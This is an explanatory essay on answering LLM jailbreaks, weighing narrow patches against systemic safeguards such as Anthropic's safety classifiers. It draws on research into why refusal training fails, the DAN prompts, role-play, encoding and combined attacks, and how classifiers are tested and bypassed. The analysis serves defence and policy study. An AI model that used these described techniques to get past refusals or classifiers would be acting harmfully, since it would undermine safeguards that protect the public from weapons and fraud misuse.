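# Patching individual jailbreaks versus investing in systemic safeguards against AI misuse

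## What a jailbreak is, and the two ways of answering one

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The term mostly applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with building a weapon or writing malicious software. A model that refuses a plainly worded request may still answer the same request when it is disguised in the right way.

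A company that learns of a jailbreak can patch it with a change aimed at that jailbreak or its close variants. It can also invest in a systemic safeguard, which defends against a whole class of harmful uses, whatever technique people use to request them. Patches tend to be quick and cheap, while systemic safeguards need more staff and computing power and get in the way of some legitimate users. According to the visible-fix thesis, one account of how companies choose, commercial pressure favours safety measures whose effect outsiders can see over measures that make a system robust. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what each kind of response stops, which in turn depends on why refusals fail.

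### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Developers first pretrain a chatbot's model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which gives it most of its abilities. In later stages, they train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and developers use the ratings to train it further. Refusal training teaches the model when to withhold knowledge, but generally leaves that knowledge in place.

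*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes for the failures, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and later work still starts from this account. Objectives compete because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe. A prompt can set these goals against each other, so that refusing would mean breaking a harmless-looking instruction that the model has been strongly trained to follow. Generalisation is mismatched because pretraining covers far more languages, formats and styles than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form but not have learned to refuse it.

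Wei and colleagues tested the idea by building attacks from each principle and then removing the part that was supposed to make them work. One attack based on competing objectives drew harmful answers from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 22 per cent of test requests. The figure fell to 6 per cent when they replaced the attack's key phrase with a bland one. To test mismatched generalisation, they compared GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read requests in a common text encoding, so the encoding was useless against it. GPT-4's greater ability created a new weakness, because it could read the encoded requests and answered some that it refused in plain English.

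Wei and colleagues took 32 of their test requests from the developers' own red-teaming, in which people try to break a safeguard with the developer's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic had used such examples to inform their safety training. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

All of this evidence is indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledged, because outsiders could not inspect how the companies had trained their models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two-cause account a hypothesis, though a prominent one. The models in those experiments are also long out of date. But Wei and colleagues' prediction that making models larger would not close the gaps by itself has held up. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) drew on a public attack competition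 run with the security company Gray Swan AI and found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance, with scores on a science benchmark accounting for about a tenth of the variation. Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and he credits the improvements his team has seen to deliberate investment by companies.

### DAN and its successors

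The best-known early jailbreak was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. Jailbreaks had circulated since ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and open datasets, shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The earliest DAN prompt in the main family they traced appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. CNBC ran a story on a ChatGPT jailbreak on 6 February, which is cited in *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a study of how people write jailbreaks.

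People kept rewriting the prompts all year. Prompts in the original DAN family averaged 426 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), while a later, more elaborate family averaged 934 and added several pretexts to the character. Jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT updates with stronger security. Most of the writers were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79 per cent did so once, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

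Shen and colleagues tested a selection of jailbreak prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, using questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's policy forbade. For prompts from the main families, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful output, barely changed between the March version (68.5 per cent) and the June version (67.1 per cent), then fell to 10.3 per cent on the November version. The original DAN family had stopped spreading after October, which Shen and colleagues tentatively attribute to continued patching.

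The November figure is less impressive for OpenAI when compared with the control. When Shen and colleagues asked the same questions without a jailbreak, the November version answered 41.6 per cent of them, about the same as in March. (The rate was high because many of the questions were mild, on political lobbying or financial advice.) Attaching a known jailbreak therefore made an answer less likely. The model refused to add one and one when the sum was placed inside one of the defunct prompts. OpenAI had not disclosed what it changed, but this is how a system would behave if it had learned to recognise jailbreak text and treated the subjects themselves much as before. Altering a tenth of the words undid much of the improvement, raising the best prompt's success rate from 47.7 to 85.7 per cent.

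The study tested frozen versions of the model, so it would have missed any short-lived fixes to the live product. It still shows that a prompt could stay useful for months in 2023. One of the five most effective prompts had been online for over 240 days.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

DAN was alarming partly because people could ask the character almost any question. Many jailbreaks unlock little beyond one specific behaviour, but a universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Davies compares it to a recipe and contrasts it with a single case of a model producing toxic output.

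The distinction matters most for CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) consider an untrained person who wants a model to guide them through a process that only experts can manage today. That person has to ask about many steps, so a trick that unlocks one of them is not much help. The answers need to be detailed, since general knowledge is already in textbooks, and reliably correct, because a novice cannot tell a good protocol from a bad one. A universal jailbreak provides all of this, in effect turning the model into a version without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues argue for this threat model without testing it, but it explains why companies and government testers put so much of their effort into universal jailbreaks in a few subjects.

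"Most harmful requests" leaves room for interpretation, so a report of a universal jailbreak means little without its threshold. Sharma and colleagues asked attackers to get answers to ten questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The nonprofit FAR.AI counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a graded scale for cyberattacks. A jailbreak that works for a single action or target scores zero for scope, and one that works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack scores three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

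Breadth is also a poorer guide to danger in cybersecurity than in weapons chemistry, because a single answer can do great damage if it reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software. Anthropic allows for this in its draft severity scale, which lets reviewers raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable technique because of one severe output.

### Four responses, from narrowest to broadest

Suppose someone posts a new role-play jailbreak. The prompt tells the chatbot to play a chemist in a novel who doesn't have to follow any rules, and people start using it to ask how to make a nerve agent.

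The company's quickest response is to block the published wording. That stops everyone who copies and pastes the post, probably a large share of the people who try the jailbreak. It misses anyone who renames the character or rewrites the opening paragraph, and the 2023 rewording results suggest that finding a rewording that works takes a handful of attempts.

Alternatively, the company can collect examples of the trick and retrain the model to refuse them. The model will then decline even if the user replaces the chemist with a pirate or a grandmother, but the same question about nerve agents will still get through in another kind of disguise. Wei and colleagues found an apparent example in Claude v1.3, which Anthropic seemed to have trained to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack on it failed, including several that worked on GPT-4. Claude also refused a harmless control question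 posed inside the role play. This was a false positive, meaning a harmless request that a safeguard blocks or diverts. Other kinds of attack still got Claude to answer all 32 test requests.

Attackers can also combine tricks. In those experiments, combinations of simple attacks worked far better than the same attacks used alone, and the strongest fixed combination succeeded on 94 per cent of requests to GPT-4. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together. If that holds generally, a developer who trains against tricks one by one must also deal with their combinations, which multiply much faster than the tricks themselves.

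A safety classifier instead targets the subject of an exchange. It is a separate, usually smaller, model or probe that reads inputs, outputs or the main model's internal activations and blocks harmful exchanges. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs from written lists of permitted content, such as common medications, and restricted content, such as the purification of restricted chemicals. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another scores the answer as it is generated and can cut it off partway. In the nerve-agent case, the model might accept the role and start explaining in character, but the classifier would still end the exchange once the text turned to production steps.

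Anthropic relied on this separation in 2026, after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken its model Claude Fable 5. The company told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only got the model past its conversational refusals, and that independent classifiers guard against the most serious risks. The technical point is fair, but it is also convenient for Anthropic because it narrows what counts as a jailbreak of the product.

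The classifier misses whatever lies outside its subject. If readers ask the fictional chemist for a fraud scheme, a chemical-weapons classifier is not designed to flag it. Davies reports that his team needed around five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests and around ten minutes on other harmful categories. In 2023, Wei and colleagues raised a different worry, that a filter weaker than the model it guards may be unable to decode a disguised request that the model decodes easily. Anthropic's classifiers partly address this because Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block attempts at coded communication in general, but it still has to detect that a request is coded.

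A working chemist and a poisoner might phrase a borderline question identically. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. Many jailbreaks get only as far as this margin and obtain nothing of much use to an attacker. However, the margin also blocks some legitimate users' requests. To reduce the inconvenience, Anthropic sends blocked Fable 5 requests to a less capable fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead.

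The broadest response combines several layers of safeguards, on the theory that an attack that gets past one will rarely get past the next. Besides classifiers and refusal training, Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring, which looks for patterns of misuse after the fact. Whoever wrote the chemist prompt presumably failed many times before it worked, and reviewers can spot a run of blocked requests about nerve agents and close the account. The company can also keep the riskiest abilities from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. That model has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and it went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. For AI agents that act inside a company's systems, Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft advises restricting the data and actions available to them and requiring human approval for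 sensitive tasks.

The *International AI Safety Report*, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, warns that even layered protections can collapse when attackers craft prompts for each filter in turn. One company's safeguards also can't stop a user from taking the nerve-agent question to a competitor, or to a model whose weights anyone can download and strip of its guardrails. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust.

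### Breadth, timing and who finds the next attack

A narrow fix can come early and a broad one can come late, so it is too simple to divide fixes into narrow, late patches and broad, early systemic safeguards. It helps to ask separately how wide a class of misuse a fix covers, whether it came before or after the jailbreak became public, and who is looking for the next attack.

An early fix can be narrow. OpenAI and Anthropic red-teamed their 2023 models and trained them on what they found, but the 32 requests in Wei and colleagues' test still got through. Developers may also act early because of a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Sharma and colleagues developed their classifiers under such a policy at Anthropic, without a public weapons disaster to respond to.

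A broad fix can equally come late. In June 2026 Anthropic learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It trained an improved classifier, which by Anthropic's account blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and also flags more harmless coding work. A classifier that judges the task, whatever the wording, is broad by design, yet this version exists because of one report. Calling it simply a patch or simply a systemic safeguard would lose half of what happened. (One could quibble about the breadth as well, given that Anthropic aimed the retraining at the behaviour in the report.)

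The question of who finds the next attack probably matters more than the other two over the life of a product, because every response described above has flaws that somebody will eventually find. In the DAN period, hobbyists did much of the searching and posted what they found for anyone to use. A company can instead employ a red team, work with government testers, or run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws that meet stated criteria. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Davies's team has found attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and worked with both companies to fix them. After the Amazon report, Anthropic opened a channel for outside researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was setting up a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock.

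## The argument that companies choose fixes outsiders can see

The visible-fix thesis gives a reason to expect that companies under commercial pressure will usually choose patches over more expensive systemic safeguards. Customers and journalists can see a chatbot fail, but they cannot measure how well it would resist a determined attacker. A patch ends the public embarrassment cheaply. Making the chatbot robust costs money and annoys users immediately, and nobody thanks the company for harms that never happen.

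No single author makes this whole argument, which is reconstructed from writing on computer security, economics and AI alignment, nearly all of it older than ChatGPT. The closest single source is a reply by John Wentworth in the comments on his *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), an essay on why trial and error may not make advanced AI safe. Wentworth argues in the reply that alignment researchers need not work on training from human feedback, because companies will do it for ordinary business reasons. He says that customers notice problems in AI products, companies have an incentive to fix them, and engineers will largely do so by collecting the bad cases and training them away, which is one of the few easy fixes they have. This explains why companies would patch, but he does not discuss jailbreaks or what a company would have to pay for something better.

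### Failures show and robustness does not

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (2001) used the economist George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones even where vendors compete. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars for sale, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers who think they have an even chance of getting a good car will offer $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain. Buyers notice, and the price drops to $1,000.

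A software developer, unlike a car owner, can choose how good the product is. But if customers cannot tell a strong product from a weak one, they will pay the same for both, and the developer who skipped the extra work saves what it would have cost. Anderson and his colleague Tyler Moore later concluded that because most users cannot tell good security from bad, developers get no reward for strengthening their code (quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper*, 2007).

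Testing helps less than one might hope. In *Beyond the Badness-ometer*, Gary McGraw (2006) described the standard penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system, as a meter whose scale runs from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows". Failing the test shows that a program is in bad shape, but passing shows only that it withstood those particular attacks. The same applies to jailbreaks. A red team that gets through in ten minutes has shown that the safeguards can be bypassed, whereas a week of failed attempts shows only that one team didn't find a way through in that time.

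Outsiders may also reward the wrong thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives an example in his 2017 fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. A security professional complains to an investor about websites that require capitals, numbers and punctuation in passwords. These sites accept "Password1!" but reject a long phrase of ordinary words that would be much harder to guess. Customers and investors are still impressed, because they take the inconvenience as proof that the company is careful.

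Yudkowsky, though, says the people who run the website are also impressed by the password rules, so his explanation is not really about incentives. If he is right, some of what looks like commercial pressure is a shortage of people who can tell good security from bad, and pressing such a company harder would mostly lead to stricter password rules.

The premise is weaker for AI companies now than it was in the DAN period. Government testers and nonprofits have begun to compare how long different safeguards take to break, so a large customer can at least learn that one model took hours and another took minutes. Akerlof's argument also fits imperfectly because his sellers know exactly what they are selling, whereas an AI developer has its own red-team results but may still hear about a serious gap from someone else, as Anthropic did from Amazon's researchers. When quality is hidden from the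 seller too, good products need not leave the market as good cars do. The argument still holds to the extent that buyers cannot pay extra for strength they cannot observe.

Outsiders can also see a failure without understanding it. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about jailbreaks, quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris on the Fable 5 bypass that alarmed American officials. She had read the report at Anthropic's request, unpaid by her account, and thought it showed "the model working as intended" for defensive work. Others may disagree, but if specialists can differ over whether an incident was a failure at all, the public pressure that the thesis relies on will sometimes push companies to fix things that barely matter.

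### What a patch achieves

McGraw, who was chief technology officer of the software consultancy Cigital, spent years criticizing "penetrate and patch". His *Testing for security during development* (1998) describes how a company releases its product, hired attackers break in, and the company repairs the specific holes they used. "Finding a couple of holes and fixing them makes everybody feel good," he wrote in *Is Penetration Testing a Good Idea?* (2005), but the system may be no more secure afterwards. He added that most customers seem satisfied with one or two holes.

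Yudkowsky distinguishes two habits of mind behind this in the first dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). Someone with what he calls ordinary paranoia imagines an attack and blocks it. Worried that a thief might read the file of users' passwords, this person encrypts the file and hides the key, then perhaps hides a second key for the first. Someone with the deeper skill is bothered by having to assume that nobody will ever read the file. That person has the computer store only a one-way scrambling of each password, which lets it check a login but gives a thief nothing to type in. Shallow defences feel satisfying to build, in Yudkowsky's account, and then they fail. (He still thinks that many of them are worth having.)

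Anderson uses arithmetic to show why fixing holes one at a time goes so slowly. He imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. On these assumptions, a defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000 bugs, with only a 1 per cent chance that the attacker's is among them. Anderson's published figures, 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, are ten times too high.

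Some real bugs and jailbreaks are easier to find than others, so attackers and defenders will find the same ones more often than this suggests. Anderson also mentions that if half the dangerous bugs are of one type, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program) might remove all bugs of that type at once. A safety classifier is an attempt to do the same for jailbreaks.

Wentworth also raises a worse possibility, that fixing visible problems can make the remaining ones harder to see. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers find it easiest to stop the program from reporting errors, which improves the dashboard without improving anything for customers. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 looks like a mild case, since it seemed to be better at recognising known jailbreak text than the forbidden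 questions themselves.

One commenter objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing, when a technique can hide some problems and still solve others. That seems right for jailbreaks, because patches seldom hide every failure. Hobbyists and researchers keep posting new attacks after a company patches old ones, so the company still learns about failures, except for useful attacks that people find and keep to themselves.

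Patches can improve security as well as relieve embarrassment. When McGraw (2002), in *Building Secure Software*, called for companies to design software securely from the start, Greg Hoglund of the security company Cenzic replied in the same magazine, defending what he called band-aids. He conceded that they do little against a skilled hacker working alone, but argued that they stop the many people who download a published exploit and give companies time for a proper repair.

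Software companies still rely on patches. Microsoft's update for September 2026 fixed a record of roughly 972 vulnerabilities, according to Bruce Schneier (2026), and the record two months earlier had been 570. The visible-fix thesis would predict that the industry keeps patching at this rate decades after its own experts explained the drawbacks. But the patching can also be explained by the fact that nobody knows how to write a very large program without holes, so even a company devoted to robustness would have to release patches every month.

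### What robustness costs, and who notices the benefit

Anderson thought that neglecting security was often rational. People want the software that everyone else uses, so early success tends to bring more success, which rewards companies that "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security can even reduce a product's value. An operating system needs other companies to write programs for it, and security rules make their work harder. AI developers are in a similar position with the businesses that build products on their models, because every harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a fault in one of those products.

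Yudkowsky's fictional security professional tells the investor to expect a novel and robust system to take at least 50 per cent longer to build than a careless one, or two years longer if that is less. She has no data for this estimate, but her argument for expecting some delay is better. A careless team can use any method that lets a careful team work quickly, and it can finish sooner by leaving out the checks.

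The argument also assumes that companies get no credit for prevention. Repenning and Sterman (2001) made this point in the title of an article on improving business processes, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. A company that blocks a question about nerve agents cannot point to an attack it prevented, and most likely there would have been none.

McGraw disputed the claim that robustness costs more. He cited figures from the engineering company TRW, which put the cost of fixing a software defect at over $10,000 late in development and under $1,500 early on. Early fixes cost less because the mistake is still only a line in a design or a few lines of code. It is hard to see how a model developer could save money this way, since an engineer can't correct a model's tendency to answer disguised questions by editing a line of code. A classifier also costs money to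 run, because it has to process every exchange.

McGraw would probably not have counted a classifier as robustness. He wrote that "we can't bolt security to the side of a software product", and he listed filtering a program's inputs, which is close to what a classifier does, among the reactive methods, alongside penetrate and patch. The nearest equivalent to Yudkowsky's scrambled passwords would be a model that had never learned the dangerous material, but such a model would probably be less useful to working chemists and biologists. In practice, then, companies choose between bolting on a safeguard against one jailbreak technique and bolting on one that covers a whole subject. The second is far better, but it is still not what McGraw was asking for.

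### A toy model

A small model shows how the premises fit together and where the argument could break. The numbers are only illustrative and the units are arbitrary. Let H be the extra harm that a systemic safeguard would prevent, compared with patching, counting harm to everyone. Let s be the share of that harm that the company itself would bear through fines, lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation. Let C be the extra cost of the safeguard, including business lost to false positives. The company invests when

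s × H > C

Suppose H is 100 and C is 20. Society would gain 80 from the safeguard. A company with s = 0.05 would spend 20 to save 5, so it patches. At s = 0.3 it would save 30, so it invests. The decision changes at s = 0.2, where the harm the company bears equals the cost.

Anderson supplies the reasoning behind s. He expects trouble wherever the party that can protect a system is not the one that suffers when protection fails. His main example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless until epidemics of fraud forced them to pay attention. American banks had much less fraud and also spent less on security, which suggests that C is not fixed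 and that a company with a good reason to care may find cheaper ways to protect itself.

A company can cross the threshold for several reasons, and only some involve outside pressure. If outsiders can measure robustness, the company may win customers by improving it. If those customers are worth 16 to the company, it would invest even at s = 0.05, because 5 plus 16 exceeds 20. If engineers cut the cost to 4, it would invest at s = 0.05 without new customers or penalties. The model also assumes that a company ignores any harm it does not pay for. Its founders and staff may dislike the thought of helping a poisoner even if the company doesn't pay for the harm, and a company that acts on that feeling behaves as if s were higher.

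Legal liability is weakest for the rare catastrophes that make people worry about CBRN misuse, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. An H of 100 might stand for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of 100,000. A company worth 10,000 would then have an expected loss of at most 10, so it patches instead of investing in systemic safeguards, however strict the courts are.

When the stakes are low, patching is the sensible choice. With H at 10 and C at 20, a systemic safeguard would waste money even for a company that bore all of the harm. Yudkowsky accepts this for software that destroys nothing important when it fails. A commenter on the second dialogue, who had worked in fraud prevention, went further and asked whether lax security is a mistake at all. Banks lose some money to fraud every year, but they take only moderate precautions and reject the elaborate ones their experts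 want, because the losses are a small part of their costs. The complaint in the visible-fix thesis applies only when H exceeds C and the company patches anyway.

### Three readings of the thesis

The claim that companies choose visible fixes has stronger and weaker versions. The strong version is that companies never invest in robustness that outsiders cannot see. A single clear exception would refute it, such as a company that spent heavily on a safeguard whose effect no customer, journalist or official could observe, without expecting to advertise it later. Such a case would be hard to document, because the public mostly learns about safeguards from companies that have chosen to announce them. But an announcement does not settle whether outsiders can see a safeguard's effect. They can know that a classifier exists, and even notice when it blocks them, without knowing how much misuse it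 prevents.

The statistical reading is only that companies usually do not pay for robustness that outsiders cannot see, so a few exceptions would not refute it. Refuting it would take a fair sample of the occasions when companies could have paid for unseen robustness, showing that they did so most of the time. That would require internal budgets and records of rejected proposals, which companies rarely publish. The statistical reading may well be true, but anyone who asserts it with much confidence is relying on general experience of how businesses behave.

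On the conditional reading, companies invest in robustness once outsiders can measure it or penalise its absence. Anderson's banks fit this reading well. McGraw likewise described Microsoft's 2002 security drive, which followed a memo from Bill Gates, as a direct response to customers who had begun to demand software that works. A company would count against this reading if it invested in costly protection well before outsiders could check for it or punish its absence, or if it kept relying on patches after good measurements or real penalties had arrived.

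It matters which reading a critic disputes, because the spread of safety classifiers since 2025 could refute the strong reading but not the conditional one, if the classifiers followed some new test or penalty. But the conditional reading is also the easiest to defend unfairly. Large AI companies are always under some outside pressure, so a determined defender can find one to explain any investment in safeguards after the fact. A fair test requires naming the pressure, showing that it came first, and checking that the safeguard had not just become cheaper in the meantime.

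### Four predictions

If companies weigh s × H, their effort should follow outside pressure more closely than severity. Suppose a company would bear 5 per cent of a harm of 100, but half of a harm of 20 because the smaller harm would be widely reported. It would lose 5 from the larger harm and 10 from the smaller, so it would assign its engineers to the smaller one. A company that guarded heavily against a severe danger few outsiders had noticed, while neglecting a minor but well-publicised one, would be evidence against the thesis.

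If the argument is right, protection should also stop where nobody outside the company checks. If government testers check whether a model will help with biological weapons and nobody checks whether it will help with fraud, the company has less reason to worry about weak defences against fraud. But a company moved purely by severity might behave the same way, since biological weapons are both more dangerous than most fraud and more closely watched. Severe kinds of misuse that nobody tests for and mild kinds that many people test for are more informative, because the two explanations predict different levels of protection there.

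Customers notice immediately when a classifier blocks a harmless request, but nobody notices the harm it prevents. If the argument is right, a company will therefore loosen its safeguards when enough customers complain. Loosening here means letting more misuse through, so making a classifier more accurate does not count if it blocks fewer harmless requests and just as many harmful ones. It would count against the argument if a company kept a safeguard tight through a long run of complaints and lost business, with no regulator requiring it.

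Finally, safeguards should do better in announced tests than against independent attackers, because a company gets credit for the results people see. Anderson saw this in security certification. Under the American Orange Book scheme, the government itself evaluated the products it meant to rely on. A later European scheme had vendors pay for their own evaluations, and the international Common Criteria did the same, so vendors had a reason to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson and Moore reported that some evaluation schemes were so badly run that approved products were less secure than random ones.

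A gap between hired testers' results and independent attackers' results is weak evidence by itself, though. McGraw noted that hired testers usually have a small, fixed amount of time. Independent attackers can take as long as they like, and people seldom publish failed attacks. The gap would support the thesis if it persisted when both groups had similar time and access, or if records showed that a developer had tuned its safeguard to the test.

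## The counterargument: classifiers built at real cost

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have run safety classifiers alongside their most capable models, accepting higher computing bills, extra staff and some wrongly blocked customers. According to the visible-fix thesis, a company under commercial pressure would usually avoid such spending. The classifiers are therefore the best evidence against the thesis if they were in fact expensive and do work, but nearly all the figures in their favour come from the companies that built them.

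### How Anthropic's first classifiers work

Before turning to classifiers, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tried something closer to patching. In early experiments, they trained a model to resist attacks that had succeeded in red-teaming, but the resistance did not carry over reliably to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. They wanted a defence that they could quickly extend to new dangers and that would withstand universal jailbreaks without making the product too slow, expensive or irritating to use.

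The method begins with the written lists of restricted and permitted content, which Anthropic collectively calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, the restricted list covers how to acquire, produce, formulate and deliver the chemicals under the strictest international controls. The permitted list is much longer and more mundane, and includes firework colours, soap making and school laboratory procedures. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential for keeping false positives down. Without it, a classifier could easily learn to flag chemistry in general.

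Anthropic then uses a "helpful-only" model, trained to assist with anything, to turn the lists into training examples. The model writes requests under each heading, then both harmful and harmless answers. The team multiplies these examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, a step called data augmentation. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and contractors supply ordinary harmless requests to balance the set. Because the examples come from the lists, the company can cover a subject before anyone has publicly jailbroken a model on it. But the jailbreak styles still come largely from past attacks, so the method depends in part on the history of patching.

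While the input classifier checks the user's message, the output classifier estimates, after each token of the answer, the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If p(t) is the estimate after t tokens, the system ends the reply as soon as

p(t) > threshold

Training this classifier is awkward, because each example has one label for the whole answer and the classifier has to make a judgement at every token. The simplest approach is to train every p(t) to match the label. In live use, however, one high score is enough to end the reply, so the number that matters is the highest score so far. Training on that maximum from the start is unstable, because each example then teaches the classifier only about its highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues therefore train on a blend,

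(1 − ω) × p(t) + ω × (highest p so far)

and raise ω gradually from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

A reply can still leak harmful information before the classifier stops it. Sharma and colleagues tested a later version on 10,000 jailbreak attempts and found that in 117 of them, about 1.2 per cent, the reply already contained harmful information when it was cut off.

### A prototype that blocked nearly half of all traffic

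Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty on CBRN questions. Of the 405 people it invited, about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs and participants' own reports to estimate that the group spent 4,720 hours in total (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is the conservative end of that range, although self-reported hours may inflate the whole estimate.

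Participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Nine reports contained more than six such answers. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report contained more than five, and the most successful participant reached six across all their reports. These successes may be overstated, because many of the best reports scored well by exploiting the automated grader. Some participants had softened a question until it was nearly harmless, while others had obtained long, rambling answers that scored points for their length.

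One report did seem to succeed on all ten questions, but a software fault had let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report. That is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but a poisoner would still have received the text. Anthropic's researchers later listed reliable infrastructure among the security requirements for a classifier.

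The prototype was strong, but it refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is too much for any company to sell it. The bounty shows that a classifier can withstand a great deal of effort to break it when its builders hardly care about false positives, but it does not show that Anthropic was willing to impose such a classifier on its customers.

The experiment also helped to show how much each layer contributes. Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against different configurations. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of them, and ordinary refusal training only lowered this to 14 per cent. Adding the input classifier brought it down to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier as well brought it to 0.5 per cent. (The starting figure is low because participants had often changed the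 meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers.)

Partial answers might still help a novice, so Sharma and colleagues offered a simple model of how much. Suppose that making a weapon takes a number of steps, all of which must succeed, and that a novice with an unguarded model completes each one with probability 0.95. They assume that an attacker as good as the best participant gets a full answer 60 per cent of the time. The other 40 per cent of the time, the attacker gets a half-detailed answer, which gives a 0.5 chance of completing the step. The chance of completing any one step is then

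0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The novice's chance of finishing a 50-step task falls from about 8 per cent to about two in a million, while the chance of finishing a five-step task falls only from 77 per cent to 27 per cent. The model assumes that a novice cannot recover from a failed step by asking again, which Sharma and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Still, the model gives a reason to think that an imperfect classifier protects much better against a long laboratory project than against a short task.

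### A version that customers could tolerate

To make the classifiers usable, Anthropic rebuilt them on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used for the prototype. It also lengthened the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. This version covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts rather than human attackers, running them against Claude with and without the classifiers. The attack success rate was 86 per cent without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them.

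The 86 per cent is not a typical rate for jailbreaks, because the team had discarded prompts that failed even against a helpful-only model. The team made the test harder by using disguises it had kept out of the classifiers' training data in 5,681 of the prompts. Sharma and colleagues report that the system refused over 95 per cent of these. The test's main weakness is that it used a fixed list of prompts, while a person blocked by a classifier will keep trying different ones.

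The new version refused 0.38 percentage points more of Claude.ai's traffic than the unguarded model did. If all the extra refusals were mistakes, that would be 3,800 extra blocked requests per million harmless ones. The estimate is rough because it rests on 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Sharma and colleagues note that the increase was not statistically significant. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for people asking about chemistry. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader CBRN subject matter, the false positive rate was about 1.74 per cent, or 17,400 per million.

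These rates depended partly on the thresholds Sharma and colleagues chose. They limited how many extra harmless requests the system could block in several test collections, then picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. A company willing to block more harmless requests could have caught more attacks with the same classifiers. It could also have caught more by spending more on computing, since larger classifiers and more training data both improved detection.

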